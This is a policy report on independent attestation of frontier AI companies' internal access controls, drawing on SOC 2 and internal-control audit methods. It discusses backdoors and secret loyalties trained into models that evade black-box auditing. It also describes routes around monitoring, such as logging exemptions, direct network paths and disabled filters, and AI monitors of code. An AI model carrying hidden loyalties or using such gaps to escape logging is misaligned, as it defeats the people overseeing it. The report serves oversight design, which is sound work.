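# External Attestation of AI Companies' Internal Access Controls

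## The controls in question and why outsiders cannot check them

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models; Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the best known. They say that they restrict what their own staff can do with those models and record what staff do. An access control is a rule about who may use, change or copy a model, together with the mechanism that enforces the rule and records those actions. In an attestation, an independent practitioner examines a subject, such as a set of controls, and concludes in writing whether it meets stated criteria. Companies already buy attestations for other purposes. A SOC 2 report covers a service company's controls over security and related matters, and in a financial internal-control audit the auditor gives an opinion on a public company's controls over its financial reporting. Nobody has settled whether the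 same method could work on the controls that an AI company applies to its own insiders, of whom the people who run the company are the hardest to cover.

Outsiders currently have little evidence to work from. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it, and describes parts of its own account as speculative because public evidence was lacking. More information has come out since, but the companies have mostly chosen what to disclose and how. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) examines a related question, how much research work the companies delegate to AI agents, and finds that each company discloses this voluntarily, sporadically and by its own metrics.

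### Insiders and what they could do

Insider misuse occurs when a company's own staff, contractors or leaders use or alter its AI models for purposes that its rules forbid, or steal a copy. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on tampered AI models, contrasts outside attackers, who have to get past a security perimeter, with insiders, who start with a valid login and know the systems.

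Several kinds of people fit this description. Research engineers need deep access to models because they train and modify them. Administrators grant permissions and run the machines that hold the records. Security staff operate the monitoring and know what it misses. Executives may have few technical permissions, but they can give orders to everyone else.

People inside AI companies get access to the strongest models first. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic used an early version of its model Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. It then withheld the model from general release because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. So for six weeks before the announcement,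 people with access at Anthropic had a hacking tool that the company considered too dangerous to release to the public.

They may also have a helpful-only model, a version without the training or filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. If a user asks for help with a pathogen, it will try to provide it. Companies have real uses for such versions. Anthropic ran a helpful-only snapshot of Mythos Preview in a trial of virology protocols, and used others to measure what the model could do without refusals. The danger is that the same snapshot would also help an employee who isn't running an evaluation.

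Other kinds of misuse change the model itself. A system prompt is text placed before every user's request to steer the model's behaviour. In an example from Stix and colleagues, an employee free to edit it could tell the model always to act in that employee's own interest. In a milder case in 2025, the press reported that xAI's Grok 3 had at one point been instructed to ignore sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation, which an xAI engineer seemed to confirm. Grok 3 was a public product, and far fewer people would be in a position to notice an altered prompt on an internal system.

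Changes to training last longer. An insider who subtly alters training data or evaluation metrics could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that persists from one generation of models to the next. An insider could also use fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Researchers do this routinely, and the resulting variants can be difficult to track.

Another risk is that an insider copies the weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can train away the safety measures and run the model with nobody logging its use. In the insider cases the TrojAI report describes, the US Justice Department charged a Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets to start a company in China, and Yahoo sued an engineer over the alleged theft of hundreds of thousands of pages of source code. As the report describes them, neither case involves the weights of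 a frontier model. Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which puts sophisticated insiders out of scope for ASL-3, one of the company's own security standards, because stopping them would take investment beyond what the company had achieved.

The definition of insider misuse has a weakness because it depends on the company's rules, which the company's leaders write. An executive who rewrites the policy to permit a use of the model, and then uses it that way, has not committed misuse under this definition. An attestation has the same weakness, because the practitioner judges controls against criteria and has no ground to object to a use that the criteria permit.

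### Why this bears on the concentration of power

A company has a strong incentive to stop employees from stealing its models, so the argument for outside verification rests more on misuse that the company's leaders might not want to stop. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. It lists leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials among the most likely to try, and it describes three risk factors.

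One is an AI workforce loyal to an institution's leader. Rulers have always depended on other people, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. AI systems that replace those people and obey a single leader remove that check. Inside an AI company, the change could look unremarkable. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, management replaces senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction, and overrules the staff who wanted ethical limits, on the grounds that the limits would reduce productivity.

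Another is the secret loyalty, a hidden disposition trained into a model to serve a particular person or group. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* specifies that somebody must have caused it on purpose, which distinguishes it from a disposition that arose by accident. Davidson and colleagues worry that AI systems could pass a secret loyalty on to their successors. A chief executive could have the company's AI systems build one into the next generation, which would build it into the one after, until an army buys systems that serve somebody else.

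*AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats simple backdoors with a trigger phrase as feasible. It judges that the models of its time lacked the agency to scheme for a master across many situations, but that later models might have it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, reports that researchers can already train rudimentary secret loyalties into openly available models in a form that evades black-box auditing, meaning tests that only put questions to the model and read its answers. It also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is weak evidence of a secret loyalty, because such a habit can arise without anyone having planted it.

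Access controls matter most directly for the last risk factor, exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to let fewer and fewer employees use their most dangerous models, but this restriction may not apply to the chief executive. He or she could demand unmonitored use, arguing that monitoring slows work down or that logs create legal liability because a court can subpoena them. Few subordinates could refuse. Someone with sole use of a model that excels at AI research could use it to insert secret loyalties that nobody else could find.

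Access controls help more against some of these dangers than others. A complete record of who used which model directly addresses exclusive access. Controls over training code and data make a secret loyalty harder to insert. Access controls do little about a leader who openly orders staff to build loyal systems, because nothing in that order is unauthorised.

Testing a finished model from outside is a poor substitute for knowing who accessed it and what they did to it. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which teams looked for a hidden objective that had been trained into a model. Teams with access to the training data found it, and a team with only black-box access did not.

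Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that all three risk factors require AI far more capable than the systems of that time, and that the two concerning loyalty also require governments and armies to deploy such systems widely. They make no claim about how many people in power would want to do any of this. Some of that capability gap has since closed. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February 2026. Pistillo and colleagues repeat this figure but note that people still set the broad direction and make the consequential decisions. As Claude's share grows, fewer human colleagues are positioned to notice what an executive asks for.

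A leader bent on seizing power could switch the controls off, and Davidson and colleagues accept that this could happen to many of the measures they propose. They answer, in part, that many of the people who might seize power could be opportunists, who would act if they already had the means but might not dismantle a working system to get them. They offer no evidence on the proportion, so this is a guess, though a reasonable one. It also explains why they want security that holds against even the most senior insiders, which is more than ordinary corporate security is designed to provide.

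### Who gets access

Stix and colleagues distinguish three patterns of access to an internal model. In the first, the whole company has access, sometimes including contractors. In the second, access is limited to teams selected for their expertise, clearance or seniority. In the third, only a few leaders have access, who may be the executives and the board, the executives without the board, or the chief executive alone.

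A model with two thousand users has many people who might steal or misuse it, but also many who know what it can do and would recognise a strange request. Reducing the number of users removes some of both. Stix and colleagues see little or no meaningful oversight left when access is limited to a handful of leaders bound by non-disclosure agreements. A company could therefore truthfully report that it had cut access to its most dangerous model by 99%, even though the cut had made the company harder to check.

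A company can also keep fewer dangerous models. Davidson and colleagues suggest making versions without guardrails only for particular evaluations and perhaps deleting them afterwards. That reduces the problem, but an outsider would still have to confirm the deletion.

### Three claims and an invented company

An outsider who hears that a company "has strict access controls" might want to verify any of three claims:

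- The control exists. There is a written rule, a list of approved people and software that consults the list.
- The control works. Over the whole period in question the software kept out everyone not on the list and recorded everyone who was.
- The control binds the people at the top. No executive, and nobody acting on an executive's behalf, can get round it unseen.

Evidence for one of these can leave the others unproven. A hypothetical company, which later sections will also use, has 2,000 staff and has cleared 40 of them (2%) to use a helpful-only model for safety research. Together, those 40 open 10,000 logged sessions with the model each quarter, or about four per person every working day. One executive, who is not among the 40, has an account with a standing exemption, a line in the access software that permanently excuses the account from both the clearance check and the logging.

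At this company the control exists, and an inspector could read the policy and the list in an afternoon. Judging by the log, it also works. But even if the inspector traced all 10,000 logged sessions to cleared people with proper research purposes, the check would miss the executive's sessions, because the exemption kept them out of the log. It would help to read the access software's configuration, or a record of the model's activity kept somewhere the exemption does not apply.

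Perhaps an engineer added the exemption before a product demonstration and nobody removed it. Outsiders cannot tell such an oversight from a deliberate back door.

### What each party to an attestation knows

An attestation involves three parties: the company responsible for the controls, the practitioner who examines them, and the people who rely on the report. For the invented company, those people might include a regulator, a government department that buys the company's models, investors, and members of the public who read a summary.

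Speaking of what "the company" knows is misleading, because people within it know different things. The executive knows about the exemption, and so does the engineer who wrote it, if that engineer still works there. The head of security may or may not know. The board quite possibly signs a statement that all use of the helpful-only model is logged, and believes it. The practitioner at first knows only what the company chooses to describe, and learns more with access to more systems, records and people. Readers know what is in the report, and can judge how thorough the examination was only from the report's description of the work.

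Readers can't easily check the practitioner's findings for themselves. Anyone can test whether a public chatbot refuses a dangerous request, but the public can't observe how a company uses an internal model. Publishing the controls in full would also be dangerous, since a precise account of who has access and how the monitoring works would help a dishonest employee. Delaney and colleagues therefore propose that companies report on insider threats to regulators in a confidential annex.

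The proposed annex would usefully list the criteria for access to each internal model, the approximate number of people at each level, the number who can use versions with reduced safety filters, and whether the company logs all interactions. But the company fills in the annex itself. The invented company would enter "40" and "yes", and the employee who typed those answers could sincerely believe them even if they were wrong.

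## How SOC 2 reports and financial internal-control audits reach an opinion

A SOC 2 report is mainly for the customers of a company that holds their data or runs software for them, while an internal-control audit is for investors in a public company. In both cases, management first takes responsibility for the controls in writing, and an accountant then gives an opinion on them.

That opinion gives reasonable assurance, which means high confidence but not certainty. Limited assurance is weaker and comes from a review, in which the practitioner mostly asks questions and makes comparisons, then reports that nothing came to light to suggest a problem. US accountants may not review internal control in this way under the standards for SOC 2 work, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes, according to a footnote in the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for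 Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). They can still carry out procedures that the parties have agreed on and report the results, but without an opinion.

### A SOC 2 examination

In the first part of a SOC 2 report, the company's management describes the system, including its machines, software, staff, data and procedures, and lists the controls. Management also signs an assertion that the description is accurate and the controls are suitable.

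METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people that tests what frontier models can do on their own, has published a SOC 2 report on its website. In *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025), METR's management describes the platform its staff use to run evaluations and makes its assertion "to the best of our knowledge and belief". An accounting firm, Insight Assurance, then gives an opinion on the description and on the design of the controls.

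Next come the criteria. The company chooses which of five categories the examination will cover: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A set of common criteria is enough for security, and each of the other categories adds some of its own. For access to AI models, these matter most:

- CC6.1 to CC6.3 deal with logical access, meaning access through software rather than through a door. The company has to restrict access to its information assets, authorise people before giving them credentials, remove credentials when the authorisation ends, and match access to people's roles.
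- CC4.1 requires the company to evaluate whether its own controls are present and functioning, for instance through internal audits or penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in.
- CC5.1 requires control activities that reduce risk to an acceptable level. Segregation of duties comes under this criterion. At the invented company, it could mean that whoever grants access to the helpful-only model doesn't also review the log.

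Each criterion comes with "points of focus" for management and the auditor to consider, which a 2022 revision extended. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) says the revision encourages companies to think about every type of access, including system and service accounts not tied to a particular person. That would be a good prompt to look for an account with a standing exemption, but it is only a prompt, because the points of focus are not criteria and the 2017 criteria did not change, as the accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023) notes.

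Many of the criteria end with the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". The AICPA explains that in a SOC 2 examination, those objectives are the company's commitments to its customers and the requirements the system has to meet. The commitments usually appear in contracts, service agreements or public statements such as a privacy notice. If the invented company has promised customers that it will keep their data confidential, but has promised them nothing about which staff may use a helpful-only model, the auditor has little to judge that use against. Requirements can also come from laws or industry guidelines, so a legal duty to restrict internal access could bring the subject into the examination.

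Management also draws the boundary of the system. METR's examination covered the production platform but not developer sandboxes or non-production accounts. It also carved out Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform. The auditor did not examine Amazon's controls, and the opinion holds only if Amazon operates the controls that METR's design relies on. These exclusions are not improper, and Amazon has its own attestation reports, which METR's staff review at least once a year. But if the invented company kept its helpful-only model on a research cluster and drew the boundary around its customer product, the auditor could issue a clean and accurate opinion without learning that the model existed.

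### Type 1 and Type 2

A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a particular date. METR's report is Type 1, as of 1 August 2025, and the auditor signed it that December. In the auditor's opinion, the controls were suitably designed to meet METR's commitments if they operated effectively, but the auditor gave no opinion on whether they did.

A Type 2 report covers a period, often a year, and gives an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout it. It also lists the auditor's tests and their results. To test CC6.2 at the invented company, for example, the auditor might sample people who gained access to the model during the year and look for an approval dated before each person's first session. The auditor might also sample people who left the company and check when their access ended.

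Suppose one of the employees who left kept a working account for three weeks. The auditor records this as an exception and asks why it happened. If the lapse is isolated, the overall opinion may still be clean, with the exception listed in the table of results at the back. The auditor qualifies the opinion if the exceptions mean the company did not meet a criterion, and gives an adverse opinion if the failures are widespread. Readers will therefore miss the smaller failures if they look only at the opinion page or get only a SOC 3 report, which contains the opinion but no detailed account of the tests.

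A Type 1 report is not evidence that access controls work, but a Type 2 report is, as long as the auditor designed the tests for that company instead of filling in a template.

### An internal-control audit

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a US public company's management to assess its controls over financial reporting. At larger companies, an outside auditor also gives an opinion on those controls. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates these auditors, who follow its standard *AS 2201*.

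The standard prescribes a top-down approach. The auditor starts with the financial statements and identifies possible errors that would matter to an investor. The auditor then examines company-level controls, which affect all the others. These include the integrity of top management, the board's oversight, internal audit, and any controls against management override, in which senior people set aside rules that bind everyone else. After that, the auditor turns to particular accounts and chooses which controls to test. Many controls go untested because they aren't needed to prevent or detect a serious error.

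The top-down approach in AS 2201 is a better starting point for an AI company than SOC 2's. An auditor would begin with the worst outcomes, such as somebody copying the weights or an executive secretly using a helpful-only model, and ask which controls prevent them. The research cluster would be in scope because the danger is there, regardless of what management had chosen to describe. AS 2201 also discourages a company from restricting the scope of the audit. If it does, the auditor must withdraw or disclaim, which means declining to give any opinion. Management's refusal to sign the required written representations counts as a restriction.

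Auditors often learn how a process works by doing a walkthrough, in which they follow one transaction from beginning to end using the same documents and software as the staff. At the invented company, the auditor might follow one session with the helpful-only model. A researcher applies for clearance, a manager approves it, an administrator adds the researcher's name to the list, the software checks the list, and the log records the session. Following this session shows how the control is meant to work but doesn't reveal the exemption, because a cleared researcher's session never uses it. However, the standard also tells auditors to ask questions that go beyond the single transaction, and an engineer asked "Are there any accounts this check doesn't apply to?" may well answer truthfully.

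The auditor then tests design effectiveness and operating effectiveness separately. A control is designed effectively if it would meet its objective when competent people with the proper authority operate it as prescribed. It operates effectively if it works as designed and the people operating it have that authority and competence. The invented company's log fails on design because it leaves out one account, so it can't record all use of the model, however reliably it runs.

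AS 2201 ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control. Asking people is never enough by itself to conclude that a control is effective. An absence of known errors isn't enough either, because the auditor has to test the control directly. An AI company therefore could not satisfy this standard by pointing out that it has never caught an employee misusing a model.

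The standard's shortcut for testing automated controls is poorly suited to AI companies' internal access controls. Auditors generally treat an automated control as less risky than a manual one because software doesn't get tired or careless. If the controls over changes to the software are sound, and the auditor verifies that the program has not changed since an earlier test, the auditor may rely on that test without repeating it. This assumes that the software treats every account alike, which is false if the code exempts one account. If that exemption was already there during the earlier test, verifying that the program has not changed shows only that the exemption remains.

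The timing also differs from SOC 2. An internal-control opinion applies as of a date, normally the end of the financial year, although the auditor needs evidence from a long enough period before it. If management replaces a control during the year and the new one runs long enough to be tested, the auditor need not test the old one for this opinion. So the invented company could delete the executive's exemption in September, whatever the executive had done with the model before that, and receive a clean opinion as of 31 December. A Type 2 report on the full year would have to take the months before the deletion into account.

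The auditor must give an adverse opinion if there is even one material weakness. A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will not prevent or promptly detect a material misstatement in its accounts. The auditor does not have to show that a misstatement occurred. Under an equivalent rule, an AI company's auditor could fail the controls because of the exemption alone, without proving that the executive had ever used it.

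But such a rule would have to define "material". Accountants have long experience judging what size of error would matter to investors, but no comparable experience judging the importance of one afternoon of unlogged access to a model that can write cyberattacks. AS 2201 does not require the auditor to look for deficiencies less severe than a material weakness, so setting the threshold too high would also reduce what the auditor has to look for.

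PCAOB inspections found that auditors had issued some internal-control opinions without proper support, and found lesser deficiencies in a further 16% of the audits covered (PCAOB, 2013). These findings are old, but they come from a field with a dedicated regulator, which AI auditing does not have.

### What a clean sample can show

Auditors can rarely check everything by hand, so they take samples. Suppose the auditor picks 60 of the invented company's 10,000 logged sessions at random, traces each one to a cleared person with a proper research purpose, and finds no deviations.

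If the true share of improper sessions is *p*, the chance that 60 random sessions are all proper is about (1 − *p*)^60. The auditor looks for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the deviation rate is below about 4.9%, because a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than one time in 20. This is useful evidence that staff generally follow the procedure. But 4.9% of 10,000 sessions is about 490, so the clean sample is consistent with several hundred improper sessions.

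The same sample is much weaker as a way of finding rare events:

| Improper sessions among the 10,000 logged | Chance that a sample of 60 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 45% |
| 500 | 95% |

If the auditor examined 300 sessions and found no deviations, the upper limit would fall to about 1%, but a sample of that size would still have only a 3% chance of including a single improper session. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to examine 9,500 sessions. The auditor would also have to recognise the session as improper, which is hard if the user typed a plausible research purpose.

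Sampling is reasonable in most financial audits, where a small error in one invoice out of thousands won't mislead an investor, but it works poorly when a single session could do serious harm. Software could screen all 10,000 entries instead of sampling them, or the auditor could concentrate on suspicious entries, such as sessions in the middle of the night or unusually large jobs.

The executive's unlogged sessions can't appear in any sample drawn from the log. The arithmetic holds only if the log is complete, and an auditor can't confirm that from the log alone.

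### What AI companies' SOC 2 reports cover

AI companies already pay for these examinations. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July 2026, lists the products that each of the company's audits covers. The SOC 2 Type 2 report covers products including ChatGPT Enterprise, the education and healthcare versions of ChatGPT, the platform that developers use to build on OpenAI's models, and the coding assistant Codex. The list contains only products for customers, with no entry for research systems, unreleased models or OpenAI's own use of its models.

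OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists the latest report as covering security, availability, confidentiality and privacy from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. The earlier report listed there covered only the first half of 2025, so the latest one tests whether the controls kept working over a longer period. It is available to customers with an account but not to the public.

Anthropic has both Type I and Type II reports, which it lists in an article about commercial products such as Claude for Work and its developer platform. It also has certificates under two international standards, one for information security and one for the management of AI systems. In a description of Claude for Enterprise supplied for a Texas state certification, Anthropic says that the product runs in a production environment that has been through a Type II assessment, and that the company keeps each customer's data logically separate.

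These reports probably test some controls on staff. The logical-access criteria apply to internal users as well as external ones, so an auditor would want to know which engineers can access the systems that hold customers' conversations. But nothing on the companies' public pages indicates that an auditor has examined who can run a helpful-only model on a research cluster, or who can fine-tune the next model before its release. The full reports might cover these controls, but a company with an attestation of its internal model access would have good reason to advertise it.

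METR's report comes closer than either company's, even though METR doesn't develop frontier models. The system it describes includes role-based access for METR staff to different tiers of models, with full audit logging. METR also lists the performance, identity and existence of unreleased models among its most sensitive data. So an auditor can examine staff access to AI models under the existing SOC 2 criteria, if the company puts that access in scope. But the report is Type 1, so the auditor did not test whether the access rules worked in practice.

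### The AI Assurance Levels

"Reasonable assurance" describes how confident the auditor is, but not how much dishonesty the audit could have withstood. The four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2026, are meant to make that explicit for audits of frontier AI companies. They cover a company's safety and security as a whole, including access controls.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the auditors get | What they could detect | What they would miss |
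|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Use of the models from outside, some documents and interviews, written statements from the company | Glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safety measures | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the models' internals, samples of logs, decision records, incident history, interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
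| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams with full access, tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs and secret systems without safeguards | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

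Brundage and colleagues were very uncertain about the costs. They considered AAL-1 achievable at the time of writing and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by about mid-2026, given enough investment. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought either might be ready in 2027 if the money came soon.

At AAL-1 the auditors would mostly take the invented company's word that 40 people have access. At AAL-2 they would look at how access works in practice, and they might find the exemption if an engineer had added it for a demonstration and forgotten it. But AAL-2 relies on the sampled areas being representative and the company not actively deceiving the auditors. If the executive had told someone to hide the exemption, a clean AAL-2 result would be very weak evidence that it didn't exist.

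Auditors at AAL-3 could demand to see the access software, which gives them a much better chance of finding an exemption from logging. But they still assume that the monitoring works as intended, and such an exemption is a gap in the monitoring. Only AAL-4 drops that assumption, and it is meant for cases as demanding as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

The AAL scale does not correspond exactly to accountants' terms. A SOC 2 Type 2 examination resembles AAL-2 in that it can run for months and rests on direct evidence. Its "reasonable assurance" sounds stronger than "moderate", but it covers only the system that management chose to describe. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. AAL-2 would be a large improvement on current SOC 2 reports as a check on ordinary staff,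 but a much weaker check on a chief executive willing to lie to the auditors.

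## What an auditor would test at a frontier AI company

An auditor needs definite criteria before testing anything. The attestation standards for US accountants require those criteria to be suitable, which means they must be relevant, bearing on the subject that readers care about; objective, or free from bias; measurable, so that different practitioners can reach reasonably consistent results; and complete, leaving out nothing that could be expected to change a reader's decision.

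The claim "Insiders cannot misuse the model" is relevant, because it is what most readers would like to know, but it fails on the other attributes. "Cannot" covers every trick that anybody might think of, so no amount of testing could settle the claim. "Misuse" depends on rules that the company's leaders write and can rewrite, which allows bias. "The model" might mean only the product that customers use, which would leave out helpful-only versions, last year's weights and any versions that researchers have fine-tuned.

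At the invented company, a narrower statement could pass:

> Throughout the year, every session with a helpful-only model ran under the account of a named person the company had already cleared, and the access log recorded the whole session.

Two accounting firms working separately would look for the same deviations. But the statement covers less, because a cleared researcher who lies about the purpose of a session still satisfies it.

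A company can also narrow its claim too far. "The log recorded every session by the 40 cleared researchers" is measurable and true, but it is incomplete because it omits an executive who has a standing exemption. One remedy is to add a criterion requiring the company to list every account that is exempt from any control, with the reason and the approver, and to state that no others exist. A single unlisted exemption would then disprove the statement, even if nobody had used it.

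The insider-threat indicators from Delaney and colleagues are a good starting point for audit criteria, though they were meant mainly for confidential reports to regulators. "Whether all interactions are logged" is easy to turn into an audit test. "Approximate counts" of people at each level of access are not, because an approximate count could be 40 when 41 people have access, and at the invented company the missing person is the executive.

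### Ten controls and their tests

For each control, the auditor needs the full population, which is everything the control should have applied to. Taking that population from the control's own records is risky because whatever escaped the control will be missing from them. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a better method, in which the auditor obtains the company's inventory of models and checks it against training job logs, code repositories and deployment systems.

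The table extends this method to ten controls. The deviations are illustrative and don't come from any standard.

| Control | Full population | Evidence | Test | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access tiers and head-counts | Every account of staff, contractors and vendors' workers, and every automated account | Approved list for each tier; permissions in the live system | Ask the access software for a decision on every account and compare the results with the lists | The software admits an account that is on no list |
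| Helpful-only models | Every version with weaker refusals or with filters off | Model inventory, settings, approvals | Send prompts that should trigger a refusal or filter to every model by every route | A model complies and is not in the inventory as helpful-only |
| Fine-tuning and training code | Every training job that ran | Job records, code history, data records | Trace each resulting model to a job, an owner and reviewed code | A model has no recorded job, or a job ran unreviewed code |
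| Weights, including retired models | Every stored copy and backup | Storage inventory, permissions, records of reads | Search storage for files large enough to be weights and match them to the inventory | A copy is unlisted, or an unapproved account read one |
| System prompts | Every prompt on an internal model, and every change | Version history, the text actually running | Compare the running text with the approved text | Somebody changed a prompt without a second person's approval |
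| Logging of internal use | Every request that a model answered | Access log, counts from the machines running the model | Reconcile the totals; send marked requests and look for them in the log | A model answered a request that the log lacks |
| Review of logs | Every session and every alert | Reviewers' notes, organisation chart | Follow alerts to their resolution and check who reviewed whom | The reviewer reports to the user, or nobody resolved the alert |
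| Multi-party authorization | Every sensitive action, taken from the system that performed it | Approvals with times and names | Match each action to an earlier approval by somebody else | The approval is missing or late, or the approver works for the requester |
| Emergency access | Every emergency account and every use of one | Incident records, password changes | Match each use to an incident and check that access ended | Somebody used the account without an incident, or it stayed open |
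| Leavers and people changing role | Everyone who left or moved | Payroll and vendor records, closing times of accounts and keys | Compare the dates | Access outlasted the deadline |

### Who can reach a model

The invented company's approved list has 40 names, but a test of all 2,000 staff accounts shows that the access software would admit 41. A computer can run this test in minutes, so the auditor has no reason to sample. However, the test can return 40 if the executive has a direct network connection to the machines that run the model, because requests over that connection never reach the access software. The auditor therefore also needs a map of every route to the model, which requires talking to engineers and reading network settings.

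Delaney and colleagues want companies to break access down by type: who can send a model prompts, who can fine-tune it, and who can reach its weights. These types overlap in practice. Davidson and colleagues point out that any fine-tuning process could produce a model that acts against the company's specification. If 300 other researchers at the invented company can fine-tune its main model, as many as 341 people can obtain a helpful-only model, and the company has cleared only 40 of them. Testing every model automatically after fine-tuning would help, although Davidson and colleagues accept that somebody might design the fine-tuning to fool the test.

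The population an auditor samples from matters just as much for training code. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that people review code before it enters the company's shared codebases. These hold the large majority of the nontrivial code used directly in developing models, but only some of the research code. An auditor who sampled changes to the shared codebases could find that every one had been reviewed and still miss an experiment run from a private folder. The auditor can avoid this by sampling from the jobs that ran.

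In the blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) infers from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that people no longer do most of the company's internal code review. If AI models do it, a criterion that requires "a second reviewer" must specify whether an AI model counts. An AI model shouldn't count if whoever wrote the code can edit the model's instructions.

A count of people with access can easily miss contractors, as a case at Anthropic shows. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which summarises the August report, filters against biological-weapons requests did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the company's human-feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them,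 and many of those vendors had no screening that could stop a would-be attacker. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of flags, so no reviewer saw the traffic, although the raw transcripts survived.

This is a real counterpart to the invented company's standing exemption, although nothing in the account suggests that anyone meant to hide anything. Anthropic's February report came out while the gap was open and did not cover these platforms as a source of risk. An auditor who used that report to set the scope of the examination would have missed them too. An auditor would probably have found the problem in an afternoon by using each route to send a prompt that the filter should block, then checking whether the prompt was both blocked and flagged.

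Anthropic later had a model screen every message people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk: 757 from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and 62 others. Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. An auditor of insider misuse would want to see the 757 internal transcripts first, but The Next Web does not mention anyone reading them.

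For weights, the population should include retired models, because a model that the company no longer sells may still be dangerous. It should also include any cloud provider staff who can reach the machines holding a copy. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, so copying out several terabytes takes longer and is easier to notice. At a hypothetical limit of 10 megabytes a second, two terabytes would take about 56 hours. An auditor could check the limit by transferring a dummy file. The limit does not stop an insider from using the weights without copying them out.

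### Whether anybody would notice

The machines that run a model usually keep their own counts of requests, for billing or capacity planning. If those machines handled 10,300 sessions in a quarter and the invented company's log has 10,000, someone has to explain the 300 missing from the log. Comparing the two can reveal the executive's sessions even if the auditor doesn't know about the exemption. It works only if the person who can remove entries from the log can't also alter the machines' counts.

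A complete log is of little use if nobody reads it. Anthropic's February figures for Claude Code, its programming tool, give some idea of the workload. For more than 90% of employees, an AI supervisor checked at least 10% of the tool's code edits and commands. It raised around 10,000 alerts a week, which other models filtered and summarised. A researcher reviewed the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. By August, according to thezvi, staff were reading about 50 a week.

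This supervisor looks for misbehaviour by AI models, so the figures don't measure how well Anthropic watches its people. The company has separate security monitoring aimed partly at malicious insiders, which the February report describes without comparable numbers. An auditor should ask for the share of sessions this monitoring covers, the number of alerts, and how many of those a person reads.

A small minority of employees had opted out of the AI supervisor, for example because they handled customer data that it could not yet protect adequately. That is a sensible reason, but the auditor would still want to know who approved each exemption. The August report also admits, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that the newer monitoring setup "offers some simple ways to disable monitoring". For an access audit, any attempt to use one should raise an alert.

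The reviewer needs to know what the user's job is. Davidson and colleagues want logs to include the user's role and duties, because some misuse looks innocent in any single session and becomes visible only over many. The reviewer must also be safe from punishment by the user, which is easy to arrange when the user is a junior engineer and very hard when the user is the chief executive, to whom the whole company reports. Stix and colleagues propose a dedicated board to oversee internal deployment and a team to enforce the rules through monitoring and human review. An auditor could test whether alerts about the chief executive reach such a board, and whether the chief executive can dismiss its members.

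### Approvals, emergencies and departures

At Anthropic, a second employee must approve requests for access to model weights and other sensitive resources. This stops one person with a stolen password or a grudge from acting alone. But a rule that requires only "a second employee" allows a vice-president to get approval from an assistant. An auditor should therefore check each approval against the organisation chart as well as the action taken. The auditor should also question approvals that come from the same colleague within seconds and at all hours, even if each one complies with the rule.

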